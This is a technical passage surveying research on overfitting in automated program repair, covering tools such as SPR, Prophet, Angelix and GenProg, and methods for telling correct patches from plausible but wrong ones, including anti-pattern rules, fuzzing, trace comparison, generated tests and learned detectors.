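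Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. They removed unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches, reasoning that a small change is less likely to work only on the tested inputs, but this made no measurable difference. They also combined at least three patches for the same fault and chose each output by vote. Voting gave no significant improvement when the black-box tests had guided the repair, because the patches' errors were too similar.

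The students overfitted too. They had the written requirements, and a grading system showed them how many black-box tests each submission passed but not what the tests were. Their fixes often failed white-box tests, and the tools' patches were not significantly worse. Having a description of the intended behaviour therefore does not prevent overfitting. But these were beginners whose grades depended on the number of tests passed, so the comparison is weak evidence about experienced programmers.

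### SPR and Prophet

GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. Long and Rinard's SPR, which also repairs C programs, searches a larger space. It can tighten or loosen the condition of an `if` statement, make a statement conditional, insert a conditional exit from a function or loop, initialise memory, and replace one variable, constant or function with another. It can also copy a statement and alter the copy.

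Many of these edits need a new condition, and testing every possible condition would take too long. SPR searches in stages instead, as Long and Rinard explain in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (2015):

1. It puts a placeholder where the new condition would go.
2. It runs each failing test while forcing the placeholder to be true or false, trying up to 11 sequences of values. If no sequence makes the test pass, no condition in that place can be expected to work, and SPR moves on.
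3. If it finds a sequence that works for every failing test, it records the values of nearby variables each time the program reaches the placeholder. It does the same for the passing tests, where the program should behave as before.
4. It looks for a simple condition, such as `x == 0` or `x != 0`, that matches the recorded decisions as closely as possible. It then runs the whole test suite on up to 20 of the best matches.

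In Long and Rinard's experiments, the second stage eliminated more than 99% of the edits that needed a new condition. In one successful repair, SPR fixed a crash in PHP's code for handling periods of time. The code checked whether a piece of text had a length above zero, but not whether the text existed. SPR added the missing check, and its patch was equivalent to the developers' fix.

Long and Rinard evaluated SPR on the GenProg benchmark, excluding 36 deliberate changes from the main count. SPR found plausible patches for 38 of the remaining 69 faults. The first plausible patch was correct for 11 of those 38 faults and wrong for the other 27. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 19 faults, so it missed a correct patch for eight of them.

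Their next tool, Prophet, had the same search space but tried the candidates in a different order. It returned correct patches for 15 of the 19 faults.

### Plausible patches outnumber correct ones

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) counted the correct and plausible patches that such systems could reach for 69 faults. It used 16 search spaces for each fault. Each space limited edits to the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements and included neither, either or both of two extensions. One extension added richer conditions, such as "less than" and comparisons between two variables, and the other added richer replacement values, such as the sum of two variables.

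For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. Of the other 24 faults, 15 never had more than one correct patch, and none had more than four. Long and Rinard then ran both tools on those 24 faults for up to 12 hours per setting and recorded every plausible patch. Outside PHP, they typically found hundreds to a thousand times as many plausible patches as correct ones. For PHP, the ratio was usually in the tens.

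In the standard setting, with 200 statements and no extensions, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for faults outside PHP, of which 7 (about 1 in 366) were correct. For PHP faults, it found 285, of which 18 (about 1 in 16) were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while no other program in the benchmark had more than 773. For three PHP faults, every wrong patch that the tools tried failed the tests.

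Many of the patches counted in these ratios must have been variations on the same edit, rather than hundreds of distinct mistakes. When the researchers allowed richer conditions, the number of plausible patches outside PHP rose from 2,564 to 10,968, although the edits went in the same places as before. But a tool that stops at the first plausible patch can still stop at any of these variations. Deletions, the only patches Kali could produce, are one common source of plausible patches.

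### The odds of accepting a correct patch

The effect of these numbers can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose that the search space contains C correct patches and W patches that are plausible but wrong, and that the tool tries candidates in random order. Candidates that fail a test cost time, but the tool never accepts them. Each of the C + W plausible patches is equally likely to come first, so the chance that the first accepted patch is correct is

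C / (C + W).

If one plausible patch is correct and 200 are wrong, a patch picked at random has a 1 in 201 chance of being correct, or about 0.5%. A developer who reviewed ten of them in random order would find the correct one about 5% of the time.

The model can include a useful ranking by making the correct patch k times as likely as any particular wrong patch to come first. With one correct patch and W wrong ones, the probability that the correct patch comes first is k / (k + W).

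| Situation | Wrong plausible patches | Chance that the first accepted patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 200 | 1 in 201 (0.5%) |
| Larger space with twice as many wrong patches | 400 | 1 in 401 (0.2%) |
| Stronger tests that reject 90% of the wrong patches | 20 | 1 in 21 (4.8%) |
| Stronger tests that reject 99% of the wrong patches | 2 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| Ranking with k = 10 | 200 | 10 in 210 (4.8%) |
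| Ranking with k = 200 | 200 | 200 in 400 (50%) |

If the larger space also contained a second correct patch, the chance would be 2 in 402, the same as before. A larger space improves the odds only if correct patches increase faster than wrong ones. The exception is a fault with no correct patch in the smaller space, where a larger space that contains one raises the chance from zero to a small value.

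A random search becomes reliable only when the tests reject nearly all wrong patches. To give an even chance of a correct patch, they would have to reject 199 of the 200 wrong ones. A search that favors the correct patch tenfold improves the odds as much as tests that reject 90% of the wrong patches.

For 45 of the 69 faults, the search space contained no correct patch. In such cases, sufficiently strong tests would reject every patch and the tool would return nothing, as happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg. A ranking can only change which wrong patch the tool returns, unless the tool also rejects patches with low scores.

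### Why larger search spaces led to fewer correct repairs

Long and Rinard's results show the same trade-off on real faults. The table below combines their figures for Prophet on PHP and the other programs. A correct patch is "blocked" if Prophet accepted a wrong one before reaching it.

| Search space | Faults with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch accepted first | Correct patch blocked | No plausible patch within 12 hours |
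|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Expanding the search space from 100 to 200 statements increased the number of correct repairs, because it added correct patches for three more faults and Prophet usually ranked them well. Expanding it beyond 200 statements never increased that number further. The largest space contained correct patches for all 24 faults, but Prophet returned one for only six.

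The decline had two causes. Richer conditions on the same 200 statements made no new faults repairable, but they created many more wrong patches that passed the tests, and the number of blocked correct patches doubled from four to eight. Going from 200 to 2,000 statements caused less blocking but added many more candidates to test, so Prophet ran out of time on four faults it could have repaired.

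Weak tests also worsen the second problem. A tool can discard a candidate at its first failed test, but it has to run the whole suite on every patch that passes. With better tests, it would reject more wrong patches early and have time to try more candidates.

A larger search space would do less harm if a tool had unlimited time and a perfect way to choose among the plausible patches, but the tools Long and Rinard studied had neither. Their result also comes from only one benchmark and two related tools. They had built both tools themselves, but the result is unfavorable to the tools, since it shows that enlarging their search spaces made them less successful.

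### What Prophet learned from human patches

SPR tries candidates in an order that Long and Rinard wrote by hand. Patches that only change a branch condition come first, and most patches that replace or copy statements come near the end. Within each group, SPR starts with the most suspicious statements.

Prophet learns how to order candidate patches from patches that human developers made in other projects. Long and Rinard's first report on the tool, *Prophet* (2015), describes a probability model with two parts. One part estimates how likely each place in the program is to need a change, based on which statements the failing and passing tests execute. The other estimates how likely each edit is to be correct.

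For the second part, Prophet describes each edit by a list of features. Some record what kind of change it is and what kind of code surrounds it. Others record how the program uses a value before the patch and how the patch uses it. A feature might record, for instance, that a patch checks a variable that the next statement goes on to use. Each feature f has a weight w, and the model gives the edit a score proportional to

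exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ).

Training sets the weights to make the human patches in the collection as probable as possible. Prophet then scores every candidate patch for a new fault and tests the highest-scoring ones first. The features describe the roles of values instead of their names, so what the model learns from one program can apply to another. Long and Rinard call it an application-independent model of correct code in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*.

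By definition, all plausible patches pass the same tests, so the test results give no reason to prefer one to another. The ranking can help choose between them because it uses past human patches, which show what kinds of change developers tend to make in similar code.

To measure the benefit of Prophet's ranking, Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reviews up to ten plausible patches for each of the 24 faults and stops at the first correct one. In the standard search space, this developer would find correct patches for 5 non-PHP faults after 45 reviews in Prophet's order, but for an average of only 2.1 after about 76 reviews in random order. The difference was much smaller for PHP, with 11 faults in Prophet's order and 10.4 in random order. The ranking helped most where weak tests had left many wrong patches to choose from.

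However, a patch that resembles past human fixes may be wrong for the program at hand. Prophet accepted a wrong patch first for four of the 19 faults that it could have repaired correctly. Its model has no description of what the program is supposed to do, so it can only improve the odds of choosing a correct patch from those that pass the tests.

### Overfitting in constraint-based repair

Constraint-based repair, a form of the synthesis-based repair introduced earlier, uses a solver instead of the random search of GenProg and RSRepair. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, found that it overfits as well, which suggests that random search is not the only cause of overfitting.

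They studied Angelix, a leading tool of this kind. Angelix replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown value and works out which values would make the program produce each test's expected output. It then looks for an expression that produces those values and stays as close as possible to the original code. By default it starts with two tests, at least one of which fails. If the resulting patch fails another test in the suite, Angelix adds that test to its requirements and continues.

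Le and colleagues used two collections of small C programs, each with a second test suite held out for judging the patches. The first was a subset of the student programs from Smith and colleagues' study. Angelix patched 81 of the 225 versions that failed a black-box test, and about three quarters of the patches failed at least one held-out test. The second collection, Codeflaws, came from programming contests. Angelix again produced 81 patches, and 44 of them (54%) overfitted. Three alternatives had higher rates on Codeflaws, between 68% and 87%. They were an older tool called SemFix and two versions of Angelix with different solvers.

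These percentages from Le and colleagues are the share of patches that failed at least one held-out test. Smith and colleagues' 75% was the share of held-out tests that a typical patch passed, so the figures are not directly comparable. A patch that fails one held-out test out of ten scores 90% on Smith and colleagues' measure but counts as overfitting on Le and colleagues'.

A program that finds the median of three numbers again shows what goes wrong. When Le and colleagues gave Angelix a quarter of the black-box tests, it had to satisfy only one requirement, that two particular conditions in the program both be false for the inputs 6, 2 and 8. Its patch met this requirement but gave the wrong answer for 8, 2 and 6. When they gave it half of the tests, these included 8, 2 and 6, for which the second condition had to be true, and Angelix found a patch that passed all the held-out tests. The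 solver satisfied its requirements exactly in both cases, but the requirement in the first case was too weak.

More tests did not always help this much. Across the student programs, Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the tests and about 79% with three quarters of them. Unlike GenProg, Angelix also did about equally well whether the instructor's tests or KLEE's guided the repair. But with the two alternative solvers, about 95% of the patches overfitted when KLEE's tests guided the repair. So the effect of the tests' origin seems to depend on how a tool uses the tests.

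Le and colleagues suggest that these tools overfit partly because they return the first solution they find. In one case, Angelix produced a wrong condition, while the other solvers found a correct one because they preferred expressions built from variables to expressions with fixed numbers. As with Prophet, the result depended on a preference among plausible patches, and that preference did not come from the tests.

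### Real faults in Java

Small programs allow controlled experiments, but their results don't show whether overfitting is as common in real software. Two studies examined this using Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects, each with the developers' tests and fix.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) is a fuller account of the Java experiment that Qi and colleagues cited. The tools produced plausible patches for 47 of 224 faults. The researchers examined 84 patches by hand and concluded that the tools could correctly repair only 9 faults. They blame tests that specify the intended behaviour too loosely, so that trivial or wrong patches pass.

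Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), used held-out tests instead. Two of them, Yuriy Brun and Claire Le Goues, had worked on the student-program study, and Le Goues had also helped develop GenProg. The team ran four tools on 357 faults: Java versions of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair; Par, which applies 12 templates based on human fixes; and SimFix, which combines patterns from human fixes with similar code from the same project. Together, the tools produced patches for 106 of the faults.

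To judge the patches, they ran EvoSuite, a test generator, on the developers' fixed version of each program and recorded that version's outputs as the right answers. They used only the 71 faults for which the generated tests covered every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the statements in each changed class. These suites were much larger than those for the student programs, with a median of 648 tests.

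The table shows how many patches passed every held-out test. For the last two columns, Motwani and colleagues took each tool's best patch for each fault and compared the patched program with the original.

| Tool | Patches that passed all held-out tests | Faults where the best patch improved the program | Faults where the best patch made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 24.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
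| Par | 13.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| SimFix | 46.1% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 19.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |

The average patched program passed about 96% of the held-out tests, while the faulty originals passed 98.3%. Most of a large program works before the repair, so a high pass rate is not evidence that the patch helped. Across the four tools, 89 of the 137 best patches brought no improvement, and 39 of those 89 made the program worse.

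SimFix's better results fit the argument that tools need information beyond the tests, but Par's results show that human patches alone are not enough. Par also used templates based on human fixes, yet it had the lowest share of patches that passed. It chose among its templates at random, while SimFix ranked the code it might reuse by similarity to the faulty code. The tools also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the ranking contributed.

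Motwani and colleagues argue that held-out tests can miss a wrong patch but never reject a correct one, so the study's figures should understate overfitting. That holds only if the developers' version is right in every detail the tests check, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favours patches that behave like the developers' fix.

The study also cast doubt on how much adding more tests would help. Larger test suites tended to produce better patches, but the difference was tiny. For GenProg, each extra test was associated with an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the share of held-out tests passed. For three of the four tools, suites that covered more of the code were associated with slightly worse patches. These were correlations, and they explained little of the variation between patches.

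The origin of the tests mattered more, as it had for the student programs. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair produced better patches with the developers' tests than with EvoSuite's, although this comparison covered only 12 faults for GenProg and 13 for TrpAutoRepair. Par showed the opposite pattern, but on only two faults. For 31 of the 68 faults Motwani and colleagues considered for this comparison, none of EvoSuite's tests failed on the faulty program, even though EvoSuite had generated them from the developers' corrected version.

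## Checking patches by running them: extra tests, traces and crash checks, 2016 to 2021

Extra tests help only if their expected results are right, and for most programs nobody has written those results down. From 2016, researchers developed methods of patch correctness assessment, which try to separate correct patches from overfitting ones once both have passed the ordinary tests. Each method replaces the missing description of intended behaviour with an assumption. Some assume little, for example that a program should not crash. Others assume that the developers' fix is right, or require a written specification.

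Any of these methods can accept a wrong patch (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). Both errors matter, because a method that rejected every patch would catch all the wrong ones but also discard all the correct ones.

### Forbidden edits

The simplest approach assumes that certain edits are hardly ever right. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark. They judged 50 of GenProg's 53 patches and 28 of SPR's 40 to be wrong. Every wrong patch had at least one of 14 simple features, and almost none of the correct patches had any. Tan and colleagues condensed these features into seven rules, which they called anti-patterns:

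1. Do not delete a `return`, an exit call, an assertion, or a call to a function with "error" in its name.
2. Do not delete an `if` statement, a `switch` statement or a loop.
3. Do not delete the only statement in a block.
4. Do not delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` statement uses.
5. Do not delete the statement that updates a loop's counter.
6. Do not insert a `return` or a jump anywhere except at the end of a block.
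7. Do not insert a condition that is always true or always false.

In the invented `area` program from the first section, rule 2 blocks patch 1, which deletes the overflow check. Rule 6 blocks patch 2, which returns the expected answer early for the tested input. Patches 3 and 4 only rewrite a condition, which the rules allow, so the rules cannot distinguish the correct patch from the one that breaks `join`.

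A repair tool can apply the rules before it runs any tests. In experiments on 86 faults in 12 C programs, this removed 40% of GenProg's candidates and 28% of SPR's. But the number of faults for which the tool returned a wrong patch fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. GenProg also lost one of its three correct patches, because the right repair for that PHP fault was to delete an `if` statement. SPR gained one correct patch, for a total of 13.

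When a rule blocked one wrong patch, the tool usually found another that no rule covered, but the replacement was often less destructive. With the rules, GenProg's patches removed less functionality for 19 faults and changed the same line as the developers for 14 more faults. In findutils, a set of file-searching programs, the original GenProg patch deleted the only `return` statement in an unrelated function, whereas the new patch deleted the statement that caused the crash. The new patch was still wrong, but it showed a developer where to look, and Tan and colleagues saw such hints as the main benefit of their rules.

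SPR can return several patches for one fault. On 49 faults from CoREBench, a second benchmark, the rules cut its output from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 removed patches were wrong. CoREBench is a fairer test than the GenProg benchmark, from which the rules came. But neither tool found a correct patch for any CoREBench fault, so this part of the experiment could not show whether the rules reject correct patches.

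The rules also seem to reduce the number of plausible patches in Java. According to *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, adding the rules to a Java version of GenProg cut the number for 14 faults from 67 to 29.

### Crashes and memory errors

Opad, a tool introduced in 2017, tests patched programs by fuzzing, which means running them on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, and checks for crashes and memory errors. It relies on the assumption that no program should crash or access memory it has no right to use, so it doesn't require the correct output for any input.

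Wu and colleagues report that Opad rejected 321 of the 427 overfitting patches in its evaluation, or 75%. When its developers built it into SPR, however, SPR correctly repaired only one more fault. Opad can also reject a valid patch that triggers an unrelated fault already present in the program, and its developers describe one such case.

Opad cannot detect a wrong answer that causes no crash. For example, after patch 1, `area(200, 200)` returns 64 without crashing. Opad's effectiveness also depends on the programming language. C programs can easily corrupt their own memory, so removing a check often causes detectable memory errors. Java prevents most errors of this kind. When other researchers adapted Opad to Java and tried it on 110 incorrect patches, it rejected none with up to 20 generated tests per patch and only three with up to 50.

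### Comparing execution traces

Yingfei Xiong and colleagues ran that Java experiment for *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, which introduced the PATCH-SIM method. They assumed that a correct patch changes how the program runs only slightly on tests that passed before the patch, and more on tests that failed.

PATCH-SIM compares execution traces. A trace is the sequence of statements that the program executes during one test. To compare traces a and b, PATCH-SIM finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting items. It then calculates

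distance(a, b) = 1 − (length of the LCS) / (length of the longer trace).

Identical traces have a distance of 0, and traces with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. A test generator called Randoop runs on the faulty program for three minutes. PATCH-SIM keeps up to 20 of the generated tests that reach the patched function.
2. Nobody knows whether the program's output on these new tests is right, so PATCH-SIM guesses. It compares each new test's trace inside the patched function with the traces of the original tests. If the closest original test passed, it labels the new one as passing, and if the closest one failed, it labels the new one as failing. It discards ties.
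3. It runs every test, old and new, before and after the patch and measures the distance between the two full traces.
4. It takes the largest distance among the passing tests, A_p, and the average distance among the failing tests, A_f. It rejects the patch if A_p is at least 0.25 or if A_p is at least as large as A_f.

Xiong and colleagues used the largest distance for passing tests because a bad patch may damage only a few of them. They used the average for failing tests because a good patch should change how all of them run.

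In the `area` example, `area(10, 20)` executes three statements before the patch: the check in `area`, the comparison in `too_big`, and the multiplication. The failing test, `area(255, 1)`, executes the same check and comparison, then rejects the input. Patch 1 leaves only the multiplication, so the old and new traces of `area(10, 20)` share one statement out of three, and the distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The table gives the results for all four patches on the original three tests. It counts the rewritten check in patch 3 as the same statement as the original check.

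| Patch | A_p (passing tests) | A_f (failing test) | PATCH-SIM's verdict | Is the patch correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete the check | 0.67 | 1.00 | Reject | No |
| 2. Special-case the input | 0.25 | 1.00 | Reject | No |
| 3. Correct the condition | 0.33 | 0.67 | Reject | Yes |
| 4. Change the shared function | 0 | 0.33 | Keep | No |

PATCH-SIM rejects patch 3, the correct patch, because it no longer calls `too_big`, and in such a short run that one missing statement is a third of the trace. In a longer run the missing statement would make little difference to the trace, but so would the extra check in patch 2. PATCH-SIM's failure on patch 4 is more serious, because a trace records which statements ran and not the values they computed, and none of the three tests shows the damage to `join`.

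Patch 4 would change the path taken by a generated test such as `join(20, 20)`. But the patched function, `too_big`, has only one statement, so the new test would be equally close to the passing and failing tests in step 2, and PATCH-SIM would discard it.

PATCH-SIM is better suited to patches that skip a lot of code. In Chart-15, a fault in a Java library for drawing charts, the program crashed if a chart had no data. A Java version of Kali "fixed" it by making the drawing function return immediately. The failing test and a related passing test checked only that no error occurred, so both passed with the patch. But in the one that had already passed, the original program drew something and the patched one skipped the drawing code, so the two traces differed greatly.

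Xiong and colleagues tested PATCH-SIM on 139 patches from five Java repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches (56%) and kept all 29 correct ones. With only the original tests, it still rejected 54 incorrect patches. On average, correct patches changed the traces of passing tests by 0.02, while incorrect patches changed them by 0.25. For failing tests, the average changes were 0.19 and 0.33.

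Weak tests caused many of the 48 false acceptances. In 21 cases, just one failing test reached the patched function, which left few or no passing runs for comparison. In 27 cases, including some of those 21, Randoop produced no useful tests.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the method on more correct patches, using 194 fixes by human developers. It rejected 16 of them (8.2%). In ten of these, the program behaved almost exactly as before on the passing tests but executed different statements, for example by calling another function that did the same job. The other six substantially changed the behaviour of the passing tests. This result is compatible with the method having kept all 29 correct generated patches, since a method that wrongly rejects 8.2% of correct patches would still keep all 29 about one time in twelve. Wu and colleagues report that PATCH-SIM rejected three of ten correct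 patches in a later test on a different set.

On the same 139 patches, Tan and colleagues' rules rejected 27 incorrect patches and one correct one. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so the two methods together would have caught 76 of the 110 incorrect patches. A limit on edit size strict enough to reject as many incorrect patches as PATCH-SIM did would also have rejected two thirds of the correct ones.

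### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

When researchers evaluate repair tools on old faults, they can also run a generated patch and the developers' reference patch on the same inputs and look for differences in behavior.

DiffTGen, introduced in 2017, generates inputs intended to make the original and patched programs produce different outputs. A person or another source, such as the reference patch, then determines which output is right. In its first evaluation, DiffTGen found inputs that exposed 39 of 79 patches as overfitting. Wu and colleagues point out that the 79 were only suspected of being wrong, so this is not a detection rate for wrong patches.

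Ye and colleagues tried a similar approach on a much larger scale, which they call random testing with ground truth (RGT). They collected 638 patches from 14 Java repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 257 of these correct and 381 overfitting. RGT then worked as follows:

1. Two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, each ran 30 times on the developers' fixed version of every program and recorded its behaviour as the expected result.
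2. The researchers ran each test three times on the fixed version and removed any that failed, since such a test does not give consistent results. About 4.5 million tests remained.
3. They ran the tests on each generated patch. A single failure was enough to label the patch overfitting.

RGT flagged 274 of the 381 overfitting patches (72%), and DiffTGen flagged 143 of the same 381. One likely reason is that DiffTGen compares only output values, while RGT also counts differences in errors and running time, so it flags a patch that raises an error where the developers' version does not. RGT also gave EvoSuite 100 seconds for each search, compared with DiffTGen's 60, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

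Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 had the same code as the developers' fix, and all of these passed. RGT flagged 16 of the other 97. Ye and colleagues examined the 16 by hand and concluded that ten were wrong. They sent the failing tests to the researchers who had labelled the patches, and those researchers agreed in all ten cases. The mistaken labels came from evaluations of six of the 14 tools.

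The other six were false alarms. Some occurred because tests used inputs that the program was never meant to handle. Three occurred because the developers' fix contained an imperfection or an optimisation that a correct patch need not copy.

Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%. That total includes patches identical to the reference, which could not have failed, and ten patches that proved wrong. Without these, the rate is 6 in 87, or about 7%, which is more informative because it covers only patches that could have raised a false alarm. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a patch, but each failure still needs checking.

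Three of the ten mislabelled patches came from Nopol, a synthesis-based tool, in the Java experiment described in the previous section. Yu and colleagues had already found tests that failed on Nopol's patches for the same three faults. Matias Martinez and Martin Monperrus took part in all three studies, so they were partly correcting their own work. PATCH-SIM's evaluation drew on the same experiment, and its 29 "correct" patches probably included these three. If so, PATCH-SIM failed to catch three incorrect patches that its evaluation counted as rightly kept.

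RGT cannot help a developer whose fault nobody has fixed yet. Researchers use it to audit research results, and they can do so with less work by reusing existing tests. Tests that an earlier team had generated in the same way detected 219 of the 381 overfitting patches.

### How far people agree

Outside reviewers might label patches more accurately than the researchers whose tools generated them. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional Java developers, 20 junior and 15 senior, to judge 189 generated patches. They divided the developers into seven groups and collected five independent judgements for each patch. The developers compared each generated patch with the known correct one and judged whether the two were equivalent in meaning.

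Wu and colleagues report that all five reviewers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%). The majority verdict matched the original researchers' labels for most groups of patches. This suggests that those researchers had not systematically favored their own tools, even if some of their labels were wrong.

Unanimity among five people is a demanding standard. If five independent reviewers each gave the right answer 91% of the time, all five would be right on about 62% of patches. The developers also had just over two minutes per patch, since each had agreed to spend an hour and judged about 27. None of them maintained the programs, and they compared each patch with a known answer, which is easier than deciding whether a patch does what the users need. The study therefore measures how consistently people can compare two pieces of code, and is weaker evidence of how well a maintainer would judge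 a patch without a known answer.

Le, Bao and colleagues also ran test generators on the 189 patches. DiffTGen exposed 27 patches as wrong and Randoop exposed 31. Together they exposed 51 different patches. This result is not directly comparable with RGT's 274 of 381, because only the 189 included correct patches, which no test should expose.

### Adding generated tests during the search

Yu and colleagues used generated tests to guide the repair tool towards a better patch, whereas the methods so far judge a finished one. Their method, UnsatGuided, works with synthesis-based tools, which turn tests into constraints for a solver. The name comes from "unsatisfiable", the term for constraints that contradict each other.

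UnsatGuided first runs the repair tool with the developers' tests. If the tool finds a patch, EvoSuite generates tests for the files the patch changes. No fixed version exists yet, so EvoSuite records whatever the faulty program does as the expected result. UnsatGuided then adds the new tests one at a time and reruns the repair tool after each. If the tool still finds a patch within twice the time it took in the first run, UnsatGuided keeps the test and the new patch. If not, UnsatGuided treats the test's expected result as probably wrong and discards the test.

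The function from the first section that goes wrong at 5, 6 and 7 shows when this works. Suppose it should return x + 1 for x from 1 to 7 (the first branch) and x − 1 otherwise.

- **Regression.** The condition 0 < x < 10 passes tests at 0, 1, 7 and 10 but breaks 8 and 9. The faulty program handles 8 correctly, so a generated test at 8 has the right expected result. Adding it forces the tool to find the correct condition, 0 < x < 8.
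- **A contradiction.** A generated test at 5 expects 4, the faulty result. The developers' tests at 1 and 7 require the first branch, and any condition that the tool can build from simple comparisons will then include 5 as well. No patch can satisfy all the tests, so UnsatGuided discards the new one.
- **Incomplete fix.** The condition 0 < x < 7 passes tests at 0, 1, 6 and 8 but leaves 7 unrepaired. A generated test at 7 expects 6, the faulty result. The incomplete patch already returns 6, so there is no contradiction. UnsatGuided keeps the test, which now protects the remaining fault.

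Any method that takes its expected results from the faulty program has the same limit. The new tests can detect patches that break behaviour that was already right, but they don't specify what the program should do where it was wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested UnsatGuided with Nopol on 224 Java faults. Nopol produced patches for 42 of them, but only two were correct. To check the patches, the researchers used the developers' fixed versions to correct the expected results in the generated tests. These tests exposed 26 of the 40 wrong patches. Of those 26, 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 caused regressions, including six that did both.

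UnsatGuided reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 cases and removed them in six. It made them worse for two patches. Among the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved, two got worse and the other nine stayed the same. Both correct patches remained correct, and one wrong patch became correct. For that bug, the developers' fix changed "greater than or equal to" to "greater than". Nopol's original patch added a condition that contradicted the existing one. With the extra tests, Nopol found an equivalent of the developers' fix in 21 of 30 runs.

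Besides wrong expected results, another obstacle to completing partial fixes was that the generated tests often missed the fault. For 25 of the 42 faults, EvoSuite never generated a test on which the faulty and fixed versions differed. For 14 of the wrong patches, even the tests with corrected expected results did not show that the patch was wrong. Faults often affect only a few unusual inputs, and a generator designed to cover the code may not produce those inputs.

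### Contracts and larger test suites

A written specification avoids taking expected results from faulty code. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues used the same collection of student programs as Smith and colleagues. The six assignments were simple enough for the researchers to write a contract for each one, stating which inputs a program accepts and what must be true of its result. They translated each generated patch into C# and used a tool called Pex to search for inputs that made the patched program violate the contract.

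The repair tools received test suites of three sizes. The original suites had 13 to 18 tests per assignment. The two larger sizes added every input within a small range, such as all combinations of three whole numbers from −2 to 2, which came to roughly 100 or 1,000 extra tests. A correct reference program supplied the expected results. Each run was limited to one hour.

| Tool and number of faulty programs | Tests used for repair | Patches | Correct patches | Runs out of time |
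|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol (297) | Original | 29 | 6 | 8 |
| | About 100 more | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| | About 1,000 more | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Angelix (232) | Original | 81 | 17 | 16 |
| | About 100 more | 28 | 23 | 48 |
| | About 1,000 more | 2 | 1 | 122 |
| GenProg (1,143) | Original | 281 | 18 | 52 |
| | About 100 more | 0 | 0 | 1,143 |
| | About 1,000 more | 0 | 0 | 1,143 |

These totals are sums of the results for the separate assignments. For Angelix with the original tests, Zemín and colleagues give different totals in their text (111 patches, 41 of them correct) and do not explain the discrepancy.

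With the original tests, most of each tool's patches were wrong. Only 18 of GenProg's 281 patches were correct, and eight of those repaired the handling of input and output text instead of the program's logic. The extra tests eliminated most of Nopol's wrong patches without reducing the number of correct ones. For Angelix, the first increase in tests cut the number of wrong patches from 64 to 5 and raised the number of correct ones from 17 to 23, mainly because the tool began to solve one assignment that it had always got wrong.

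The second increase left Angelix with one correct patch, and more than half its runs reached the time limit. GenProg, which has to run tests on every candidate, finished no runs with either of the larger suites.

The extra tests took up time that the tools needed for the search. The lost repairs do not mean that the tests were wrong, since a correct patch would have passed them. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between adding tests during the search and applying them to finished patches. Once the patches are finished, more tests can only reduce the number accepted, and they reject a correct patch only if a test itself is wrong. During the search, more tests can also change which patches the tool tries and how many it has time to try. A tool could search with a small suite and keep the large one for checking the result, which would have preserved GenProg's 18 correct patches. But whenever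 the larger suite rejected a patch, the tool would have to resume the search or return nothing.

Contracts can contain mistakes, and Pex can miss violations because it searches only part of the possible behaviour. The larger difficulty is that the researchers could write complete contracts only because the programs were so small.

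## Learned detectors, and whether any detector beats picking at random, 2019 to 2026

A learned detector predicts whether a new patch overfits by using patterns in earlier patches that people or tests have labelled. It needs neither a contract nor new tests, but it can work only if wrong patches to different programs have something in common.

To build a detector, researchers collect labelled patches, turn each one into a list of numbers, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the numbers. Detectors differ mainly in where the numbers come from.

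### Features, embeddings and contrastive learning

*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes ODS, a detector for Java patches that uses 202 features its developers defined by hand. ODS extracts these features by comparing the structure of the code before and after the patch. Of the 202, 150 describe the changed code and up to three statements on either side, for example whether the patch removes a whole block, 26 record common repair patterns, such as adding a check for missing data, and 26 describe the context. The classifier combines many small decision trees into one estimate of how likely the patch is to overfit.

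One Nopol patch added a condition that compared two global variables. PATCH-SIM, which compares execution traces, accepted the patch. ODS correctly rejected it, because correct patches in its training data tended to use local variables. But ODS also rejected three patches identical to the developers' fixes. These patches replaced a method call with a call to another version of the same method, and ODS had no feature for that kind of change.

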